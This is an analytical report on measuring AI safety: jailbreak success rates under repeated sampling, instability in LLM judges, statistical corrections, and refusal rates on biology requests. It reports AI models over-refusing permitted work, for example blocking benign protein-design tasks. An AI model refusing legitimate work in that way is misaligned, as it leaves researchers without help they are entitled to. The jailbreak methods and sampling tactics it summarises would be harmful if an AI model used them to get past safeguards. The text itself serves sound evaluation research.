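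A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at low temperature the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so that 2 requests out of 10 always succeed and 8 never do. The one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%, because repeating a request changes nothing. Now suppose that at a higher temperature the first 2 requests succeed 60% of the time and the other 8 succeed 10% of the time. The one-shot rate is still (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 20%. But a request with a 10% chance succeeds at least once in 49 attempts more than 99% of the time, so the any-of-49 rate is now close to 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift in their data. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

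Most of the effect on the 13B model therefore came from sampling varied responses and counting only the best one. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the flat rate on the 13B model does not generalize to all models.

For the same reason, researchers who report an any-of-*K* rate for a new attack should first show that it beats repeating the unmodified request the same number of times. A large comparison of 17 attacks gave each attack about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests, its baseline, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that comparison's 160 unmodified requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so these rates are not strictly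 comparable.

### What repetition does to a judge's mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain repetition, sending Llama 2-7B each of their 50 requests 100 times without any attack. They used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, their software's default. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT judge. An author's informal reading put it at about 42%.

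If that reading is roughly right, a single refusal was a poor guide to what this model would do when asked repeatedly. But the gap between 42% and 100% also shows that an any-of-*K* rate accumulates the judge's errors along with the model's failures. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each harmless response, independently each time, it will pass at least one out of 50 for about 39.5% of requests, even if the model never gives a forbidden answer. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be inadequate for picking the best of 100. In this experiment, some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

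StrongREJECT can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a project in which people labeled 6,642 responses that the small fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labelers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or about 22% (the paper reverses the percentages for agreement and disagreement). In one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the best, but it became the worst when each attack's success rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. For the same reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting it as a success.

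These results don't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.90 that Souly and colleagues found for the same judge, because the two samples are very different. Souly and colleagues' labelers saw ordinary responses, including many refusals that any judge would recognize. The later project kept only responses that the judge had flagged. Many of these came from attacks that search through large numbers of candidates, and such searches tend to find responses that the judge misjudges.

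### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the estimands to be quantities whose comparison would support the claim if the auditor knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, requires each success rate to measure its estimand well. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails the first condition and would fail it even with a perfect judge. Keyword matching fails the second if the claim is about useful help.

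The choice of requests can also distort success rates. The 160 "harmful" requests in the comparison of 17 attacks include questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any provider's policy. The researchers reported success rates above 0.80 for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. Their own figure of 0.83 for plain repetition comes from the same 160 requests, so some of the successes it includes are probably harmless answers to harmless questions. Even with the same judge throughout, the ranking can be wrong if that judge errs more often on one attack's outputs than on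 another's.

Coherence is easy to lose even when the requests, the judge and the model all stay the same, because most attacks have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attacks on Mistral-7B with the same 100 requests, PAIR under nine settings and bijection learning under 36. They summarized each in three ways:

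| Summary across settings | PAIR | Bijection learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best single setting | 69% | 81% |
| Average over all settings | 40% | 16% |
| Share of requests reached under at least one setting | 88% | 100% |

Bijection learning wins on the first and third lines and loses clearly on the second. The average depends heavily on which settings the researchers included, since adding ineffective ones lowers it. Adding settings can only raise the figure on the third line, where bijection learning also had four times as many tries. On a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR won on all three lines, so changing the summary statistic doesn't always change the winner.

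These differences are easy to miss because papers use the same term for different statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack succeeds on (the third line of the table above), and another uses it for the success rate of the single best variant (the first line). Other summaries fall between the average and the worst case. In a joint safety test with Anthropic, OpenAI reported Goodness@0.1, which Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes as a model's average score on the most harmful 10% of jailbreak attempts.

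Developers also differ in how much of the curve they publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks. A customer could not have told from these documents which of the two models would better resist repeated attacks.

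## One safety benchmark graded under twelve judge instructions

The three judges in the jailbreak comparison applied different standards, so some disagreement was to be expected. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the standard fixed and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded every response under twelve sets of instructions, all of which defined a harmful response as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behavior in the request.

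Six of the instructions told the judge to split the response into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim gave such information. The other six asked for a single overall verdict. In each set of six, three instructions described the judge as an experienced safety expert and three described only the task. For each of these four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions that were meant to be equivalent.

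| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rephrasing within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |

If a company had set a limit of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have failed under nine of the twelve instructions. Most of the variation came from rephrasing. DeepSeek's rate was 21.1% with the instruction "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The third version in every group gave the highest rate for five of the six models, which is too regular to be chance. Zhang suggests that the expert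 descriptions in these versions ("seasoned content safety specialist") made the judge stricter, but the same thing happened in the groups without them.

The ranking of the models was much more stable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, apart from one tie with GPT-4.1. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two instructions averaged 0.89, so on average slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine instructions, a lower rate under two, and the same rate under one.

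Zhang also randomly resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times to see how much the order depended on which requests were in the benchmark. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed between at least two instructions in 84% of these samples. The order of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 differed in 52%, so MiniMax's first place is less secure than DeepSeek's last place, although Zhang describes both as stable. The order of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 never changed, but DeepSeek's rate was higher by 10 points under one instruction and by 32 under another.

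### Copyright requests and the missing reference labels

Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, and the harmful rate on them varied by 39.6 points across the twelve instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The copyright swing alone would move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate over all six models moved by about 12, from 5.7% to 17.6%, so most of the instability seems to come from copyright. This breakdown is approximate because the paper's category averages imply an overall rate of 9.4%, while its main results average 12.2%.

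Zhang's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about whether a copyright response is harmful, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition also fits copyright poorly, since a paraphrased passage is hardly "actionable information". This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who cares only about weapons or cybercrime, but a swing of a few points may still be large relative to the rate. On chemical and biological requests, for example, the rate averaged 5.5% and varied by 4.3 points. The harassment rate didn't vary because the judge never found a harmful response.

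In a second experiment, Zhang divided the twelve instructions among three judge models. The average tau fell to 0.74, or about two pairs in 15 changing order, and the average Cohen's kappa between two sets of verdicts fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The harmful rate was highest with GLM-5 as judge, at 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 had received only the third version in each group, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17.0% under those same four instructions in the main experiment. GLM-5 was therefore the more lenient of the two, and its higher rate came from the instructions it was given.

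Nobody labeled the responses by hand, so these results don't show which instruction is right. DeepSeek's true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 37%, or outside that range.

### Replacing the judge, or running it again

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) also kept the responses fixed but replaced the judge. They studied Garak, a program that sends a model many known attacks and reports a success rate for each kind. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and compared Garak's judges, mostly fixed rules such as text matching, with a language-model judge, Grok-4.1. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses, and in six they disagreed on more than half.

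The two judges disagreed on 97% of the "Misleading" category but only 1.3% of "Continuation". Judges guessing at random would agree fairly often, so these two were probably using nearly opposite definitions of success in "Misleading". Erez and colleagues conclude that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. They also report raising the accuracy of Garak's judging from 72% to 89%, but they measured accuracy mainly against labels from another language model, GPT-5.2, and used human labels only as a check.

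Even the same judge with the same instructions can change its verdict. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that the evaluation software of Japan's AI safety institute did not set the judge's temperature, so the model provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline responses passed only about half the time. At a temperature of 0, one or two of seven borderline responses still changed between runs. Zhang used a temperature of 0 and collected each verdict once, so random variation may explain a few of the disagreements, but it would not consistently favor the third version.

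### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

A judge can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Suppose a share *a* of all responses is truly harmful. The judge correctly flags TPR × *a* of the total. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *a*) of the total. On average, the measured rate is therefore

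measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

This is enough to reproduce the range of results for DeepSeek V3. Suppose that 25% of its responses are truly harmful. If the judge catches half of them under one instruction and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75, or about 13%. If it catches 90% under another instruction and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The first, cautious instruction underestimates the true rate by about 12 percentage points, and the second, strict one overestimates it by about as much. These error rates are invented, and other error rates with a different true rate would fit the same results.

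The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*, which is linear in *a*. If the judge has the same error rates on every model and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the models' expected measured rates will be in the same order as their true rates, but closer together. This may be why Zhang's rankings were more stable than the levels.

The order is no longer safe when the judge's error rates differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally unsafe, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each:

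| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, and a larger test would make the false difference more convincing. The auditor has to measure the two kinds of error separately for each system, because the judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both and would not reveal the problem.

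Judges can misgrade one model more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own responses along with those of five competitors. If it graded itself more leniently, its rank would be too favorable under all twelve instructions, and comparing the instructions would not reveal this.

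### Correcting the rate with human labels

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the two systems above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%.

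In practice, the error rates have to come from a sample that people have labeled. Suppose a judge grades 2,200 responses, and people also label 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 40 | 4 |
| People: harmless | 16 | 140 |

The estimated TPR is 40/44, or 0.909, and the estimated FPR is 16/156, or 0.103. If the judge flags 30% of the other 2,000 responses, the corrected rate is (0.300 − 0.103) / (0.909 − 0.103), or about 24%.

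The correction can be small even when the judge makes many mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that caught 52 of 63 flawed add-ons in a hand-checked sample and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones. The correction raised the measured rate of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly canceled out.

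When a behavior is rare, false alarms usually outnumber correct detections, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3% will report 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. When the measured rate is lower than the estimated FPR, the correction gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers made similar points, and replaced negative results with zero.

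Dividing by TPR − FPR also makes the correction unstable when a judge barely distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about 20% of the known failures of agents handling customer transactions. If such a judge flags 5% of conversations and has an FPR of 0%, the corrected rate is 25%. If its FPR is 4%, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04), or about 6%. Few auditors will have enough human labels to reliably tell an FPR of 0% from 4%. *Catching One in Five* therefore treats a near-zero rate from a weak judge as uninformative about the true rate.

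A confidence interval for the corrected rate must account for uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides such an interval and a way to allocate the human labels that narrows it.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

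estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the labeled sample).

In the example, people called 22% of the 200 responses harmful, while the judge flagged 28% of the same responses and 30% of the others. The 200 responses were apparently a little milder than the rest, so the estimate should be higher than 22%, by an amount that depends on the weight λ. With λ = 1, the estimate is 22 + (30 − 28), or 24%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 23%. The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 5.7 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, the same precision would require about 400 human labels.

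This works even if the judge is inaccurate. If the judge labeled responses by tossing a coin, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be nearly the same as the one from human labels alone. But the human-labeled responses must be a random sample of the ones the auditor wants to describe. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use labeled responses from elsewhere, provided the judge has the same error rates on them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an auditor could then measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for many models, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human labels for each model.

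Reusing the error rates saves a lot of labeling, but it can make the comparison between systems less accurate. Suppose the auditor of systems A and B pools the human labels from both, in equal numbers, and gets an average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 38% for A and 62% for B. The true difference is zero, but the correction has increased the measured difference from 14 points to 23.

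### Requests on which careful people disagree

Both methods treat the human label as the truth. But for some responses, a careful person may find both "harmful" and "not harmful" reasonable, because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement between people because a single person can see both answers as correct. Most labeling projects use forced choice, where the person must pick one answer. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every answer the person considers reasonable.

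Suppose that out of 100 responses, 20 are clearly harmful, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, people call all 20 unclear responses harmless. Judge X finds the same 20 responses unclear but calls them harmful when forced to choose. Judge Y calls the unclear responses harmless, as people do, but misses 10 of the clearly harmful ones. Under forced choice, X agrees with people on 80 responses and Y on 90, so the auditor chooses Y. With response sets, X would have matched people on all 100. A company that wants to block anything possibly harmful would also be much better off with X.

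Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels are not enough to recover the response sets unless the instructions cover the unclear cases, for example by offering a "maybe" option. They also compared commercial models as judges on 11 labeling tasks. When the task was to find toxic online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first under response sets. In the published version, which compares nine models, they report that the usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method chose.

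The choice of agreement measure can also affect which judge is chosen. Cohen's kappa compares one final label per response, while other measures compare the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's. When the task was to rate whether summaries were fluent, one of these distribution-based measures favored GPT-3.5 Turbo. Choosing it over Claude Sonnet 3.5 added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries. The choice of measure did not always matter. On a test of logical inference between sentences, the judge with the best kappa also gave the most accurate rate.

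These experiments are limited because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values taken from how the judge models behaved. The experiments show that forced choice can lead to a bad choice of judge if people behave as assumed, but how often this happens with real labelers is less certain. The remedy requires fairly little extra labeling, since collecting both kinds of label for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

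An auditor who wants to correct a harmful rate must first decide how to count the unclear responses. In the example with 100 responses, the true rate is 20% if they count as harmless and 40% if they count as harmful, and more labeling won't settle which is right. Many responses to Zhang's copyright requests may be unclear in this way. The large swings on those requests may therefore partly reflect a question that the shared definition of harm left open. If so, more accurate judging would not remove them.

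### Rerunning an audit under every defensible choice

In psychology, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency*, in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step, run the analysis for every combination, and report all the results. They applied it to a published study of 275 women, which had found that the link between fertility and religiosity depended on whether a woman was single. The original analysis gave a *p*-value of 0.012, below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

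That analysis depended on choices such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single, and whether to leave out women with irregular cycles. Steegen and colleagues found five such choices with two to five options each, which gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones. The effect was statistically significant in only 7 of the 120. The original result was calculated correctly from one defensible set of choices, but a reader of the paper could not have known how few sets produced a significant effect.

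Zhang's main experiment is a small multiverse with twelve versions of one choice, the judge's instruction. An auditor could also vary other choices, such as how to treat the roughly 4.6% of the judge's replies whose format Zhang's program could not read. The auditor could leave them out, count them as harmless or count them as harmful. With those three options and three judge models, the twelve instructions would become 108 analyses. Zhang's second experiment covered only some combinations of instruction and judge model, which is why GLM-5 could appear stricter than it was.

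Averaging the results or counting how many support a conclusion gives every analysis the same weight. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that many choices that look arbitrary are not. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide a real effect. They recommend sorting choices into those where the options are equivalent, those where one is better, and those where researchers do not know. They would include only the first kind in an ordinary multiverse and treat analysis of the third as exploratory.

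An auditor who wants to know how often an attacker gets useful help should therefore leave out keyword matching and put one-shot and any-of-*K* success rates in separate multiverses. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reran a computational social science study as a multiverse, kept two types of regression apart because they estimated different quantities.

Zhang's twelve instructions are harder to classify. They state the same standard and none looks better worded than the others, but the third versions consistently give higher rates, so the instructions are evidently not interchangeable. Averaging over all twelve gives DeepSeek V3 a harmful rate of 26%. The average would have been 21% if Zhang had written only the first two versions in each group, and 36% with only the third versions. It therefore depends on how many instructions of each kind the researcher happened to write. The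 range has a similar weakness, because adding instructions can widen it but not narrow it.

The same problem affects any multiverse, since someone has to decide what goes into it. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method by Short and colleagues (2026), observes that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong basis in theory. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, warns that researchers can still add or omit options selectively, and suggests asking a wider group to propose them.

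Human labels are a better basis for weighting the judge instructions. The judge graded the same responses under all twelve of Zhang's instructions, so a single labeled sample would be enough to estimate its error rates under each. An auditor could then discard the instructions that perform badly and correct the results from the others. If the corrected rates still differed by more than sampling error, the judge's error rates on the labeled sample must have differed from those on the remaining responses.

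## Refusal rates of nineteen models on biology requests

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and what a high rate means depends on which requests the auditor sent. HarmBench and the jailbreak tests consist of requests that a model should refuse, so a model that declined everything would get the best possible score on both. To detect over-refusal, an auditor also has to include requests that the model should answer.

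*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first dedicated test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions and 38% of the safe ones. GPT-4 refused 97.5% and 6.4%, respectively. Llama 2's overall refusal rate was higher almost entirely because it refused more safe questions.

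*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help designing proteins. It has 47 sets of requests. The three requests in a set describe the same task, but one has a benign target, one a borderline target and one a dual-use target. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline targets come from pathogens that require a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. Dual-use targets are toxins or come from the most tightly regulated pathogens. Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals between the classes should come from the target.

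Each model received each request five times, with the same short instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Three judge models labeled the responses by majority vote, and nearly all their serious disagreements were over which kind of refusal a response was. The strict refusal rate counts open refusals and responses that deflect the request or answer a different one. It ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

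The paper's methods section gives a different definition, which leaves out deflections and counts empty or off-topic responses instead, but the published rates match the definition given here. Under the methods section's definition, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use requests would be 31.0% instead of 42.1%.

### Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues argue that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model refuses the right requests. They use Youden's J, a statistic from medical diagnosis:

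*J* = refusal rate on requests the model should refuse − refusal rate on requests it should answer.

J is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes, 0 for one that refuses both kinds of request equally often, and negative for one that more often refuses the requests it should answer. J equals TPR − FPR, which also appears in the Rogan-Gladen correction, where the classifier is the judge rather than the model under audit.

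Suppose an auditor sends each of two models 100 dual-use and 100 benign requests. Model C refuses 50 of each. Model D refuses 95 of the dual-use requests and 5 of the benign ones. Both have an overall refusal rate of 50%, but J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, is 0 for C and 0.90 for D.

Weidener and colleagues calculated J from the dual-use and benign requests, leaving out the borderline ones. These are the results for eight of the models:

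| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All requests | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 |
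| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused most often and barely distinguished between the classes. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Those two versions already refused every dual-use request, so the extra refusals in 4.7 had to be in the other classes. Based on the majority result across five runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. SC Media also reported user complaints that Opus 4.7's safeguards blocked harmless work, including computational structural biology.

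Grok's first place is less certain than the drop in Opus 4.7's score. Grok led the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (J = 0.677), by 0.11. Each class contains only 47 requests, and repeated runs of a request often give the same result. If they always did, the standard error of Grok's lead would be about 0.09, while the drop of 0.43 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would still be more than four times its standard error. Grok's lead also depends on leaving out the borderline requests. Counting them as requests to refuse would shrink the lead to about 0.01.

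J has an advantage over the overall refusal rate because it doesn't depend on the mix of requests. In RefusalBench, where each class makes up a third of requests, Grok 4.20 refused more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 Mini. If 98% of requests were benign and 2% dual-use, Grok 4.20 would refuse 4.6% of them and GPT-5.4 Mini 5.1%.

### Does refusal rate misrank the models?

According to the paper's subtitle, refusal rate "misranks" frontier models. Kendall's tau between refusal rate and J, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.63. The two statistics put 137 of the 171 model pairs in the same order and 29 in opposite orders, and the other five are ties. Kimi K2.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 appears in 18 of the 29 reversed pairs, and without these two models tau rises to 0.80. Refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to J mainly for models that refuse almost everything.

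Even these reversals are errors only if J is the right standard, and J depends on how the requests are labeled. Weidener and colleagues wrote the dual-use requests with a legitimate research purpose but counted them as requests to refuse. A binder (a protein designed to attach to a target) against a toxin may be a step toward an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) labels one such task as routine because it resembles published antivenom research. If all the dual-use requests were legitimate, every refusal in the main benchmark would be a mistake, and the model with the lowest refusal rate would be the best. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell justified refusals from over-refusals without independent experts.

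They also tried 15 requests openly aimed at causing harm, whose correct label is hardly in doubt. When these replace the dual-use requests, Grok 4.20 still comes first, with a J of 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. Tau between the two versions of J is about 0.50, which is lower than the tau between refusal rate and the original J. Recognizing an openly harmful request and treating a risky target differently in an ordinary research request seem to be separate abilities, so an auditor who reports J has to specify which one it measures.

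Grok 4.20 does not lead on another benchmark, *BioTIER*. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used it to test 52 models on 542 expert-written biology requests, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144 when the user is a member of the public. Their published rates give a J of about 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.7, between 0.75 and 0.78 for Grok 4.20, and between 0.80 and 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 again does worse than Opus 4.6, but by much less than 65%. The two benchmarks differ more on Kimi K2.6, which in BioTIER refused under 30% of the risky requests and almost none of the benign ones. BioTIER covers biology much more broadly than RefusalBench, and the two teams may have accessed the model through different services.

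The right label can also depend on who is asking. Marshall and colleagues put 149 of their 398 risky requests in a class that a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. Some developers already make this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can apply for wider access through a verification program. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's refusal rates as 62.9% on the 249 most dangerous requests and 67.3% on the other 149. If Beam answered every benign request, its J would be 0.65 for the public but only 0.29 for verified researchers, because refusing a researcher any of those 149 requests would count as an error.

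J also gives one percentage point of wrongly answered dual-use requests the same weight as one point of wrongly refused benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused 73.6 points more of the benign requests than Grok 4.20, while Grok answered 18.3 points more of the dual-use ones. Someone who considers a point of wrongly answered dual-use requests more than about four times as bad as a point of wrongly refused benign ones should therefore prefer Opus 4.7, despite its much lower J. Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at first and expected many false alarms, because misuse could be catastrophic. LatchBio, one of the companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal, scores models by a weighted sum of hazards refused and routine tasks completed, so an auditor must at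 least choose the weights openly.

Refusal rate is the right statistic for a researcher who wants to know whether a model will do the work, provided the tested requests resemble the researcher's own. Someone who works only on human proteins needs the benign column, where Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses 3.8% of requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refuses 33.3%, although Opus has a much higher J. Even that column may be too broad, since the four Anthropic models together refused between 10% and 100% of benign requests, depending on the type of task. In an automated pipeline, one refusal can stop every later step. If refusals were independent, a five-step job would finish 82% of the time at a per-step refusal rate of 3.8%, and 13% of the time at 33.3%.

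Weidener and colleagues also begin with this question. All five work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they write for people who build such pipelines and have a commercial reason to want fewer refusals. BioSecBench-Refusal, which labels the toxin task as routine, also comes mostly from people at biotechnology companies. BioTIER comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and labels more dual-use material as unsuitable for the public. These affiliations don't make the measured rates wrong, but the labels used to compute J involve a judgment about acceptable risk, and people with different interests can be expected to make it differently.

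### Filters outside the model

A request to a commercial model usually passes through other software, which may block the request before it reaches the model or block the answer before it reaches the user. Weidener and colleagues counted blocked responses as refusals. Of 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the reason label "safety policy". When the researchers tried four other instructions on a sample of 36 requests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use request. Amazon Nova Pro, by contrast, went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt. The researchers conclude that Anthropic's refusals probably come largely from a filter, and that their results describe the service a customer gets, which may differ from what the model would do alone.

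Wintermute and colleagues tested AI agents and counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%. The filters seemed to react to alarming words in a request, and tasks with a hazard hidden in an attached file often got through. Nearly every combination of model and agent software refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Taken at face value, these refusal rates would give a negative J, but Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task, and they argue that no single pattern of refusals is right for every use.

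Refusal rates can quickly go out of date because a company can change a filter without releasing a new model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test of Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks, its refusal rate on risky requests had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of its refusals came from the provider's software in the first test, but almost all did in the second. The share of benign requests it answered changed by at most about two points. Over the same period, the refusal rate on risky requests fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20. A customer relying on the earlier ranking would have been misled about three of the four models retested.

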